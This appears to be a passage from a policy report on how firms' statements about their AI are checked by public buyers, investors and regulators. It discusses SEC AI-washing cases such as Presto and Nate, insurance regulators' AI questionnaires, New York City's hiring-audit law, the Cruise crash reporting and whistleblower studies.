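### Why AI is harder to inspect than cybersecurity

An assessor can check whether a contractor requires multi-factor authentication by watching someone log in. The requirement is on a fixed list, two competent assessors should usually agree on whether it is met, and the answer remains true until someone changes the settings. Even under these favorable conditions, the score MORSE gave itself was 246 points too high. Suppliers' unchecked answers about AI warrant at least as much suspicion.

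An AI system's quality depends on how often it makes mistakes, which varies with the cases it receives. A chatbot might answer 98% of questions about pensions correctly but only 80% of those about disability benefits. An agency therefore can't tell from a list of controls whether the system is good enough for its own cases. The system can also change whenever the supplier updates the model, so a certificate that lasts three years, as CMMC's does, could still be in force after several versions of the product have been replaced.

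In one respect, though, AI is easier to check than a contractor's cybersecurity, because the buyer can repeat a test without visiting the supplier. Suppose a benefits office buys software that drafts decision letters. Before signing, it runs 1,000 old cases through the system, and experienced staff find serious errors in 20 of the letters. The supplier then updates the model. The office reruns the same cases overnight, and staff find serious errors in 45 letters, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewing the letters still takes staff time, but a high-confidence cybersecurity assessment takes most of a week at the contractor's site.

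The office should keep the correct answers to itself and ban the supplier from training on the cases, or the supplier could improve its results on those cases without improving the product. The office should also replace some of the cases each year, since old letters won't contain questions about new benefit rules.

Tests like these can't show what employees do with the drafts. To find that out, the office needs something closer to a defense inspection, with a review of approval records, interviews and perhaps an afternoon watching caseworkers.

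### The five test questions

A public buyer with good contract terms can check most of the answers better than an insurer or an ordinary customer can:

| Test question | What the contract can require | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | A list of the scores and recommendations the product makes | The agency's own case files |
| Model and version | The exact version, and notice before it changes | Version records, and the same test cases run after each update |
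| Human review of each output | Named reviewers and stored approvals | A sample of approvals, and a visit to watch the work |
| Training on customer data | A ban on training without consent | Account settings and the supplier's contract with the developer |
| Incident in the past year | Prompt reports under an agreed definition | The supplier's incident log, and complaints to the agency |

The agency often makes the decisions about people itself, so it holds much of the evidence for the first question and may have to publish some of it in its own AI inventory. But if it hires a contractor to screen applicants, it also needs access to the contractor's files.

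Defense contractors have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. An agency could set a similar deadline for reporting AI errors, as long as the contract defines what counts as an error.

The hardest thing for the agency to check is still whether its data was used for training, because its inspection rights may not reach the developer. The False Claims Act can help even without an inspection. A supplier that bills the agency while knowingly breaking a promise not to train on the agency's data risks triple damages, and an engineer who sees the agency's files in a training set could earn a share of the money recovered by reporting it.

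## What firms tell investors about their AI

Shareholders rarely have a right to inspect the kind of records a public buyer can demand. A listed company publishes one account of its business for everyone, and investors decide whether to believe it. But they can sue over a misleading statement, even one the company made voluntarily.

In the United States, a listed company describes its AI to investors mainly in the annual report it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Frontier developers that list their shares must file one too. A company is most likely to promote its AI in the business description, which covers what it sells. In the risk factors, it lists what could go wrong, such as a chatbot giving bad advice. In management's discussion of the results, executives explain changes in revenue and costs, and may credit AI with savings. Companies also describe their AI in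 press releases and investor presentations, often in looser language.

The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors sign the annual report, and the two executives certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no material false statement, which makes the report an attestation. An outside auditor gives an opinion on the financial statements and reads the rest of the report for conflicts with them, but doesn't test whether the company's "proprietary AI model" works, or even exists.

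### When a statement breaks the law

Private startups don't file annual reports, but the fraud rules still apply when they raise money. A statement about AI is unlawful only if it is false, or misleading because of what it leaves out.

The information must also be material. According to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins applied the usual test to AI in a 2026 speech. Under that test, information is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would care about it when deciding whether to invest. The information doesn't have to be decisive, so this test is somewhat easier to meet than one requiring that the truth would have changed the decision.

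Shareholders who sue under the main anti-fraud rule must prove that the company lied or was reckless and that they lost money as a result, but the SEC can bring some charges for carelessness alone.

Vague statements are hard to challenge in court. Judges tend to treat "our AI is transformative" as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A 1995 law also protects many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company included meaningful warnings or shareholders can't prove it knew the forecast was false. Companies face more risk when they imply measurable performance they can't substantiate, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Washing Lawsuits Expand the Boundaries of Securities Fraud Risk* (2025). A cautious lawyer might therefore change "our AI handles 95% of orders" to "our AI improves ordering", which removes the only part an investor could have checked.

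### Few rules specific to AI

US securities rules require very little that is specific to AI. In June 2024, SEC staff said that existing requirements could apply to material information about AI, but their statement created no new obligations. Staff would consider whether a company described its own AI uses and risks and had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

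In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define "artificial intelligence", disclose how the board oversees AI, if it does, and report separately on how they deploy it, including any material effects on internal operations and on consumers. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog about the liability of directors and officers, reports that the committee found "a lack of consistency" in current disclosures. The committee wanted companies to include this information in existing sections of their filings, such as the business description and management's discussion, according to Free Writings & Perspectives.

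A definition would tell investors what a company meant, but each company would choose its own, so investors still couldn't safely compare two companies' answers.

Atkins opposed the recommendation. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* reports that he has since argued that a new requirement for every new technology could bury investors in information and "do more to obscure than to illuminate". Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why companies that use AI differently should have to make similar disclosures. She also worried that asking about board oversight could push companies into setting up oversight they didn't need. That concern is reasonable, since a company can create a committee just to have something to report, but it is a weaker objection to asking which AI systems the company already uses.

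The SEC had not turned either the staff statement or the committee's recommendation into a rule by 30 October 2026. The agency has been trying to reduce disclosure burdens elsewhere. In November it proposed its most sweeping overhaul of executive pay disclosure since 2006, partly to reduce public companies' compliance burden, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). New AI requirements seem unlikely under the current leadership.

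### Delphia and Global Predictions: missing technology

In the simplest AI-washing cases, the firm didn't have the AI it claimed. In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI "smarter" so that it could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI and machine learning capabilities it had claimed between 2019 and 2023. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

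Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither admitted or denied the findings.

The SEC did not explain in its announcement how it discovered the problem, but it thanked three members of its examinations division for their help. That division inspects investment advisers and can ask for internal records before anyone suspects fraud, so an inspection may well have contributed to the discovery. Most listed companies don't face such routine inspections.

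### Presto: people behind the automation

Presto Automation had a working product, Presto Voice, that took orders at drive-through restaurants, but people did much of the work that the company credited to AI. The D&O Diary suggests that the SEC's action against Presto may have been the agency's first AI-washing case against a company that files public reports.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every unit Presto installed commercially before September 2022 used speech technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto nevertheless referred to "our technology" in filings and mentioned Hi Auto only briefly.

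Presto then began installing units with its own technology. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. But the software in these units turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

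Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order entered by a worker in the Philippines counted as needing no intervention. Even by that definition, the rate for Presto's own technology averaged 85% in December 2023.

Executives knew that the wording could be misleading. In January 2023, one objected that Presto was reporting high accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Senior executives' signatures give investors little added assurance if the company has no process for checking its filings.

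Investors could discover some of this through their own research. By December 2022, an asset manager had found that Presto had only one commercial deployment of Presto Voice and no patented technology. But an analyst who covered the stock didn't know how much of the work was done by people until Presto disclosed it in November 2023. Presto corrected its statements only after learning of an SEC investigation. The SEC's order does not explain what prompted the investigation.

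In January 2025, Presto agreed to an SEC cease-and-desist order. It paid no fine, as the SEC took the company's finances and cooperation into account. Nasdaq had already delisted Presto's shares. The company had received about $59 million from two share sales while it was making misleading statements.

### Nate: a hidden automation rate

In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app that let users buy from almost any online store with one tap. Saniger told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. According to Quinn Emanuel, he also allegedly contrasted competitors' "dumb bots" with Nate's intelligent machine.

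In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million from investors based partly on his claims that AI completed users' purchases. According to the office, the app's true automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

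An investor who tested the app by buying a pair of sneakers would have received them whether software or a person had placed the order. The best evidence was an internal dashboard showing the automation rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and falsely justified this by calling the data a trade secret. Grossman's argument about silence applies well here. A founder with a 95% automation rate would usually gain by showing it to investors under a confidentiality agreement, so an investor who asked for the figure and didn't get it should have assumed it was low.

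In 2022, years before the charges, The Information reported that Nate used human labor instead of AI, according to Fortune (2025). Saniger could not raise more money after the report, and Nate dissolved in January 2023, according to Holland & Knight (2025). This timing doesn't establish that the article started the investigation. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

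### Newer cases and the chance of punishment

More recent disputes often concern what a firm's AI can earn or achieve. In August 2026, the SEC filed settled charges against GenesisAI, a startup, and its former chief executive, Archil Cheishvili, alleging that they had misrepresented projected revenue, the company's valuation and existing customer demand (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). An investor could check a claim about existing customers by calling a few of them, without knowing anything about the model.

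Shareholders have brought many more cases. They filed 51 AI-related class actions in five years, and a significant majority included allegations that the company had overstated or misrepresented its AI, according to figures from the consulting firm Secretariat in Fortune (2026). These figures include claims that may fail.

The SEC can pursue only a few exaggerations. It filed 348 enforcement actions on all subjects in the year to September 2026, including 235 standalone actions (SEC, 2026). That continued a decline, although the agency's leaders say they don't judge success by case counts (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). The known penalties are also small compared with what a company can raise. If an exaggeration brings in an extra $1 million, a $225,000 penalty wouldn't remove the profit even if detection were certain. Private lawsuits and the risk of prison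 for individuals are probably stronger deterrents.

### Comparing what firms say with what they do

Investors can also look for signs of AI work outside a company's own statements. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, measured AI investment by US public companies during the 2010s from the skills on employees' résumés. They found that companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment. An investor could use the same measure to check whether a company that promotes its AI employs anyone who could build it, although the study itself examined growth rather than honesty.

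The main weakness of judging companies' AI claims by whether they employ AI specialists is that a company can use a lot of AI without them, by buying software. Suppose 100 companies tell investors that AI is central to their business, and this is true of 60 of them. Of those 60, 20 employ specialists and 40 buy their AI instead. Of the 40 companies whose claim is false, only 5 employ specialists. An investor who distrusts every company without specialists will distrust 75 companies, 40 of which are telling the truth.

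Nate would also have passed a check based on hiring, and probably one based on AI spending. According to the prosecutors, Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired a team of data scientists to develop it.

Patents would have been more useful in Presto's case, because their absence raised a fair question about whether what it called "our technology" was its own. But a patent is evidence of an invention and doesn't show that the company uses it, and most companies that deploy AI have no reason to patent software they buy.

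Labor costs may be a better test of claims about automation. Suppose a company's orders rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a month and its payments to contractors rise from $20,000 to $190,000. The labor cost per order has fallen only from $2.00 to $1.90, so people are probably still doing most of the work. If the company is listed, an auditor has also examined its accounts. But companies often combine contractor payments with other costs, and then the investor has to ask for the breakdown.

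### What filings leave out

All these cases were brought against firms for claiming too much. Investors have much less protection when a firm doesn't mention its AI. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that, under a key part of the main anti-fraud rule, shareholders can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading. Presto's omission of Hi Auto was misleading because Presto had already described the technology as its own.

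Even an honest filing can omit AI use that matters to people other than shareholders. Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in revenue uses AI software to reject several thousand job applicants a year. An insurer that covers discrimination claims would want to know, but the software may not be material to shareholders. Shareholders also have no grounds to sue if the software never causes a visible loss.

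The SEC may be looking for companies that understate their use of AI as well as those that exaggerate it. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, has said that agency lawyers are watching for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. In October 2026, he said the main concern was accurate disclosure of material information (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). That could include understatement, but only if the missing information is material and the company had a duty to include it.

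Risk factors may not correct this bias. A company that warns investors about AI errors or biased decisions has to admit that it is exposed to them, but even companies that barely use AI have a good reason to include these warnings, since they help protect a company's forecasts from lawsuits.

Suppose 30 out of 100 companies use AI to make decisions about customers. If 27 of those 30 and 52 of the other 70 include a general warning about AI, a company with the warning has a 34% chance of using AI in this way, compared with 30% across all 100 companies. A specific warning is far more useful. If 6 of the 30 describe a system they use to decide who gets a loan, and only 1 of the other 70 does so by mistake, a company with such a description has an 86% chance of using AI to make decisions about customers. However, the other 24 companies that use AI in this way describe no such system.

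Lawsuits could push companies to give more specific warnings. Some US courts have allowed cases to proceed against companies that warned a harm "could" happen when it already had. The D&O Diary predicts many lawsuits over undisclosed AI risks and cites one in which shareholders accuse Reddit of playing down how AI was affecting its business. But that case concerns AI deployed by Google, so a ruling against Reddit might do little to make companies describe their own use of AI.

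### The five test questions

| Test question | What a filing may contain | What an investor can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | A general warning about bias | Lawsuits by customers or job applicants |
| Model and version | The name of an important supplier, but rarely a version | The supplier's own announcements |
| Human review of each output | A claim about automation | Labor costs per order or customer |
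| Training on customer data | A general warning about privacy | The company's public terms and privacy policy |
| Incident in the past year | Incidents and lawsuits that the company considers material | Court records and news reports |

Investors can learn little from any of these documents about which model version a firm uses. A change of supplier is more likely to be material than a change of version, as it would have been for Presto. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank asked whether Presto could keep serving its largest customer if its supplier, Hi Auto, ended their relationship.

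Human review is unusual because investors and customers may want to hear opposite things about it. Investors tend to like automation because it reduces labor costs, while a restaurant chain may be glad to hear that people check the orders. In October 2022, a senior Presto executive told colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. That same month, Presto claimed in an SEC filing that its product eliminated human order taking. A customer without inside access may find such a contradiction by comparing a supplier's due-diligence form with the supplier's statements to investors.

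## What firms tell regulators and public registers

A regulator can order a firm to answer questions and then demand the records behind the answers, which most shareholders can't do. Some regulators use this power to question firms in private. Others make firms publish information for anyone to check, or require a report only after something has gone wrong.

### Questions under examination powers

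US states license insurers and examine them from time to time. In Wisconsin, an examiner can send an insurer the Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire* (May 2026). The insurer has ten working days to reply, and the examiner can follow up with further requests. The request cites the commissioner's legal power to examine insurers, and a separate law keeps the answers confidential.

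Much of the form consists of tick boxes. The insurer states whether it has a formal AI program and an inventory of the systems that make or support insurance decisions, whether it documents each system's data and bias checks, and which parts of the business use AI. It must then list every AI tool it uses, with the supplier and purpose of each. For each application, it gives the type of model, the sensitivity of the data, and who in the business is responsible.

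The list is the most useful part because an examiner can compare it with the insurer's software payments. It also makes a false "yes" to the inventory question harder to keep up, since a company without an inventory would have ten working days to produce something like one.

When an examiner asks an insurer whether its suppliers use AI, the insurer can answer "unsure". Admitting ignorance to an examiner is safer than admitting it on a customer's due-diligence form, and the examiner learns where to look next.

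The form doesn't define AI, although it refers to a state bulletin on how insurers should govern AI. The box for pricing reads "decision support only; humans approve filed rates", so an insurer whose software adjusts individual quotes by itself has no box that fits. Nobody has to sign the form, but an insurer that lies to the office that licenses it risks far more than a lost contract.

### The commissioners' tool

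Wisconsin is also one of the states testing a longer set of questions from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) set out a plan for ten states to use the tool from January to September 2026. The pilot officially started in March with twelve states, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). By August, regulators had renamed the tool the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement". PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that they wanted to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it is not a certification, a rating or a law.

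The September draft, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts:

- **Exhibit A** asks how many AI systems and models the insurer uses in each area, such as underwriting or claims.
- **Exhibit B** covers policies, testing and oversight of suppliers.
- **Exhibit C** asks for details of each high-risk model, including its version number.
- **Exhibit D** covers the data that goes into the models, such as income or driving behavior.

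A regulator can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer's use of AI looks limited, and the insurer has some control over the count of models reported there. The regulator may set the threshold above which a model is material enough to count, or let the insurer choose and explain one. The insurer also sets the criteria for "high risk", which determine which models the detailed questions in Exhibit C cover.

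If an insurer with 40 models counts only those that affect more than $10 million in premiums a year, it might report eight and leave out one that rejects a few hundred claims for a rare illness. The draft reduces this problem by asking for an inventory with the insurer's own risk rating for each model. An examiner can then learn that such a model exists and dispute its rating if it seems too low.

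Regulators and insurers also had to decide how to treat generalized linear models, statistical formulas that can estimate, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident. Several commenters wanted to exclude them. Counting them as AI may mean that a car insurer that has priced policies the same way for decades reports a lot of AI, but excluding them could let an insurer leave out the model that most affects its customers' premiums. The September draft puts them in their own column, next to columns for generative or agentic models and for everything else. Regulators can then include or ignore them, so the total doesn't depend on the insurer's preferred definition.

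The insurers' answers are confidential, so the public results of the pilot are mostly changes to the questions. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of changes, explains that the previous version only implied the request for a model inventory. Insurers that use the checklist must now give the name and page number of the document that supports an answer. This makes it quick to check what an insurer's policy says, but not whether the insurer follows it.

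The results don't measure how accurately insurers answered. Comparing states would also be difficult because each state could change the questions, and NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes states using them in several kinds of examination and in more general inquiries.

Minutes of an August meeting, also published by the NAIC (2026), give some idea of what insurers say when they don't have to produce evidence. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said the most consistent answer to questions about AI governance was that a human is in the loop. When a commissioner asked whether this came in conversation or in written procedures, Imsirovic replied that most of it came in conversation and that he had not seen much documentation. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such documents, so some insurers may have them, and an examiner can find out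 by demanding them.

Insurers' trade groups wanted the NAIC's AI evaluation pilot to be voluntary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned insurers that a state could make participation mandatory. A voluntary pilot would probably attract the insurers with the best records, and regulators would learn little about how the questions work for the others, though the trade groups have a fair point about the burden of answering an unfinished form.

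### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires firms to publish information rather than questioning them privately. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that employers must also post the audit publicly and notify candidates that the tool is in use.

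In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Employers that posted no notice may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 30%, and an interview and work experience 35% each, doesn't have to publish anything.

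Outsiders can't see these weights, so the study doesn't establish how many of the 391 employers complied with the audit requirement. The compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if all of the other 373 employers had a covered tool, to 100%, if none of them did. Wright and colleagues therefore call the result "null compliance". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

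The same discretion may make the published audits look better than the tools in use. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer that gets a bad result can also give the score less weight, decide that the law no longer applies, and not publish the audit.

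A published audit also has limits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller concluded enforcement was "ineffective".

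Two reviewers looked at the same companies and got very different results, so the city's clean findings were weak evidence that the companies complied. But the 17 are potential breaches, and one company can account for several. Some may turn out to be lawful once someone examines how the employer used its scores.

The comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), noted that the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their AI nor posted an audit. Complaints can't easily fill this gap, because a rejected candidate who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

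At present, an employer with something to hide can stay silent without lying. The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement, even if it has no covered tool. An employer that uses scoring software but considers itself exempt would have to name the software and explain how much weight the score gets. Inspectors could then check a sample of these explanations against hiring records.

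### Official AI inventories

Governments also publish lists of their own AI systems. Agencies don't risk losing sales by answering honestly, so their mistakes suggest how often confusion alone produces wrong answers. However, some AI uses trigger extra duties, which can still pressure agencies to answer inaccurately.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 large civilian agencies' lists of their AI uses. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, such as a missing development stage, and two listed uses that they later decided were not AI. When the Department of Homeland Security submitted a newer inventory in response, GAO found that it still had gaps.

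The GAO checked the lists mainly against the government's instructions. This reveals empty fields but is a poor way to find unlisted systems.

Later reviews show how much the lists depend on definitions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number of AI uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that listed uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Over the same period, the totals at the Department of Energy and NASA fell. Officials at both attributed the drop to a clearer definition of research and development in the reporting instructions, so NASA's lower total does not necessarily mean that it was cutting back on AI.

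The GAO considered the 2024 data reliable enough for a general overview, a much weaker endorsement than confirming that each entry is accurate. It didn't repeat the 2023 test on all the agencies, so the two reviews don't show whether accuracy has improved.

The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, Hansen reports for MeriTalk. Officials told the GAO that this was partly because they believed the agency had no qualifying AI systems, although it was using at least one. The agency had an internal inventory in 2024 but never released it. Officials couldn't fully explain why, because of staff turnover and poor documentation. The agency published a list of seven uses in March 2026.

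Reporting had been legally required for years, but that didn't help because nobody at the agency was clearly responsible for finding the answer.

New York City's government also depends on its agencies to report their own AI tools, as a state audit noted in 2026. A city spokesman replied that the annual list published in March contained a record number of tools, according to City & State New York (2026). A longer list might mean that agencies are reporting better or only that they are using more AI.

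### The Cruise crash

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required companies that make or operate self-driving cars to report certain crashes. In 2023, a company had one day to report a crash if the automated system had been active within 30 seconds of it and the car had hit a pedestrian or somebody had gone to hospital. (The limit for serious crashes is now five days.)

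On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise sent NHTSA a written report the next day. It described the first collision and the taxi hitting the woman, but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials that day.

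The taxi's cameras had recorded everything. Cruise said it had played the full video to regulators at meetings on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's staff let the video "speak for itself" and didn't mention the dragging aloud.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop, and had learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

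Losing its permits was a greater penalty for Cruise than the fines, which came later and were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions of dollars. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. In November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A California utilities regulator had collected another $112,500. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

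Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had meant to deceive them. The company's later admission is harder to reconcile with an innocent mistake. The omission probably came to light quickly because several agencies were looking at the same crash and could compare what Cruise had told each of them.

### When a duty to answer helps

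Cruise had little choice about whether to report. A woman was in hospital and the police had attended the scene, so a missing report would have been obvious within days. Cruise filed the report the law required, and the video made it possible to prove that the report had left something out.

New York's hiring law has neither advantage. It applies when an employer gives a score enough weight, and only the employer knows the weight. The insurance commissioners' tool falls in between. An insurer can influence which models count as high risk, but the regulator can ask for the inventory and overrule the insurer.

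A duty to answer is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when outsiders can observe what triggers it, the regulator can get the underlying record, and the firm has a license or permit to lose. It improves accuracy less when firms don't know the truth, as the Small Business Administration showed, unless the regulator also makes them search.

Penalties can also discourage honest reports. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials from President Trump's AI task force recommended in November 2026 that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure. This could work well if it protects a firm from being punished for what it admits. For example, a firm that reports a chatbot's error within a week might get a lower fine. Extending the same protection to false or incomplete reports would be a mistake, because NHTSA's case against Cruise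 depended on being able to punish them.

Few companies that deploy AI have a duty to report incidents as definite as the one for self-driving cars. Some states have begun to require incident reports from frontier developers, but a retailer whose chatbot misleads a thousand customers usually doesn't have to tell any regulator.

### The five test questions

| Test question | What regulators ask | How a regulator can check |
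|---|---|---|
| AI in decisions about people | Wisconsin asks which insurance functions use AI; New York City requires an audit of covered hiring tools | Individual applicants' files, and the weight given to each score |
| Model and version | The NAIC asks for both, but only for high-risk models | Run records and supplier invoices |
| Human review of each output | The NAIC asks whether a human is in the loop for systems that affect consumers | Cases in which a reviewer changed the result |
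| Training on customer data | The NAIC asks what data the insurer's models use and where it came from | Data records, and contracts with suppliers |
| Incident in the past year | NHTSA requires reports of specified crashes | Video, police reports and complaints |

A firm can claim "a human in the loop" even if a person reviews only one output in a hundred. Imsirovic suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged or changed an AI result, or stopped the process. A large company can easily find a single example, so an examiner would learn more from the number of results changed. A panelist at the NAIC's June meeting pointed to a stricter definition of the reviewer in Colorado's AI law, which requires companies to designate a trained person with the authority to override important automated decisions.

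An insurer's answers to the NAIC's questions about data can show that it trained a pricing model on its own customers' driving records, but they are less likely to show what a supplier did with the same records. One insurer told the NAIC that it might be unable to provide this level of detail about systems it licenses from others, and other commenters noted that general-purpose models often come without a record of their training data.

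State insurance departments already receive complaints from policyholders, so they have some evidence of incidents that doesn't come from the insurer. But someone whose claim was rejected by software will usually complain about the rejection without knowing that AI was involved. To use these complaints as evidence about AI, an examiner has to give the insurer the claim numbers and ask which system handled each claim.

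## How misreporting is caught

A regulator who asks about one rejected claim usually has a complaint to start from, but most false answers about AI never attract that much attention. Those that are caught mostly come to light in four ways: someone who knows the truth speaks up, a loss leads to an investigation, two of the firm's documents contradict each other, or an outsider tests the system.

### People who speak up

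In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposed alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder class actions against companies with at least $750 million in assets. After removing suits that looked frivolous, such as those that settled for under $3 million, they had 216 cases. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light.

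The company's own management or board exposed the misreporting in about a third of the cases. No single group dominated the other 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of them, short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all cases. Internal audits uncovered 15%, and external audits only about 2%.

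The two samples contain different crimes. In 90% of the ACFE cases, someone stole or misused their employer's property, and only 6% involved false financial statements. An employee who reports a thief helps the employer, but one who reports a false insurance application may cause the employer to lose its cover. The class actions are therefore a closer match for AI misreporting, although they are more than twenty years old and leave out small companies.

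Dyck and colleagues also found that, of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In healthcare, where government payments make whistleblower rewards under the False Claims Act more likely, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An employee is therefore probably more likely to expose a false answer given to a public buyer than the same answer given to an insurer.

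Tips are fairly slow. Half of the frauds that ACFE members discovered through a tip had lasted at least 12 months, and the median duration of financial statement fraud, discovered by any means, was 24 months. An insurance policy typically lasts a year, so a tip about misreporting in the application could easily arrive after the policy has ended.

An employee can expose a false answer only by knowing both what the firm said and what it does. In a large company, the people who know one often don't know the other. The engineer who knows that nobody reviews the chatbot's replies has probably never seen the insurance application, and the risk manager who filled it in may never have met the engineer. Whoever wrote the anonymous Delve post was unusual in knowing both the answers on the company's forms and the facts. A firm that wants to find its own mistakes could show its answers to the staff who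 run the systems.

Tips can't reveal what nobody at the firm knows, such as which model a supplier's gateway really uses. They will also rarely reveal shadow AI, because the people who know about an unapproved chatbot account are the ones using it.

Both studies count only frauds that somebody found. Dyck and colleagues point out that theirs also misses frauds that a company stops so early that the public never hears of them. A route's share of the known cases can therefore be much larger than its share of all frauds, found or not. Suppose 200 firms give false answers about their AI, and employees expose 30 of them while lawsuits expose 5. Employees would account for 86% of the 35 known cases, but they would have exposed only 15% of the false answers. The published figures can help an insurer decide which routes to encourage, but they can't help it estimate how many of its clients' false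 answers will come out.

### Investigations after a loss

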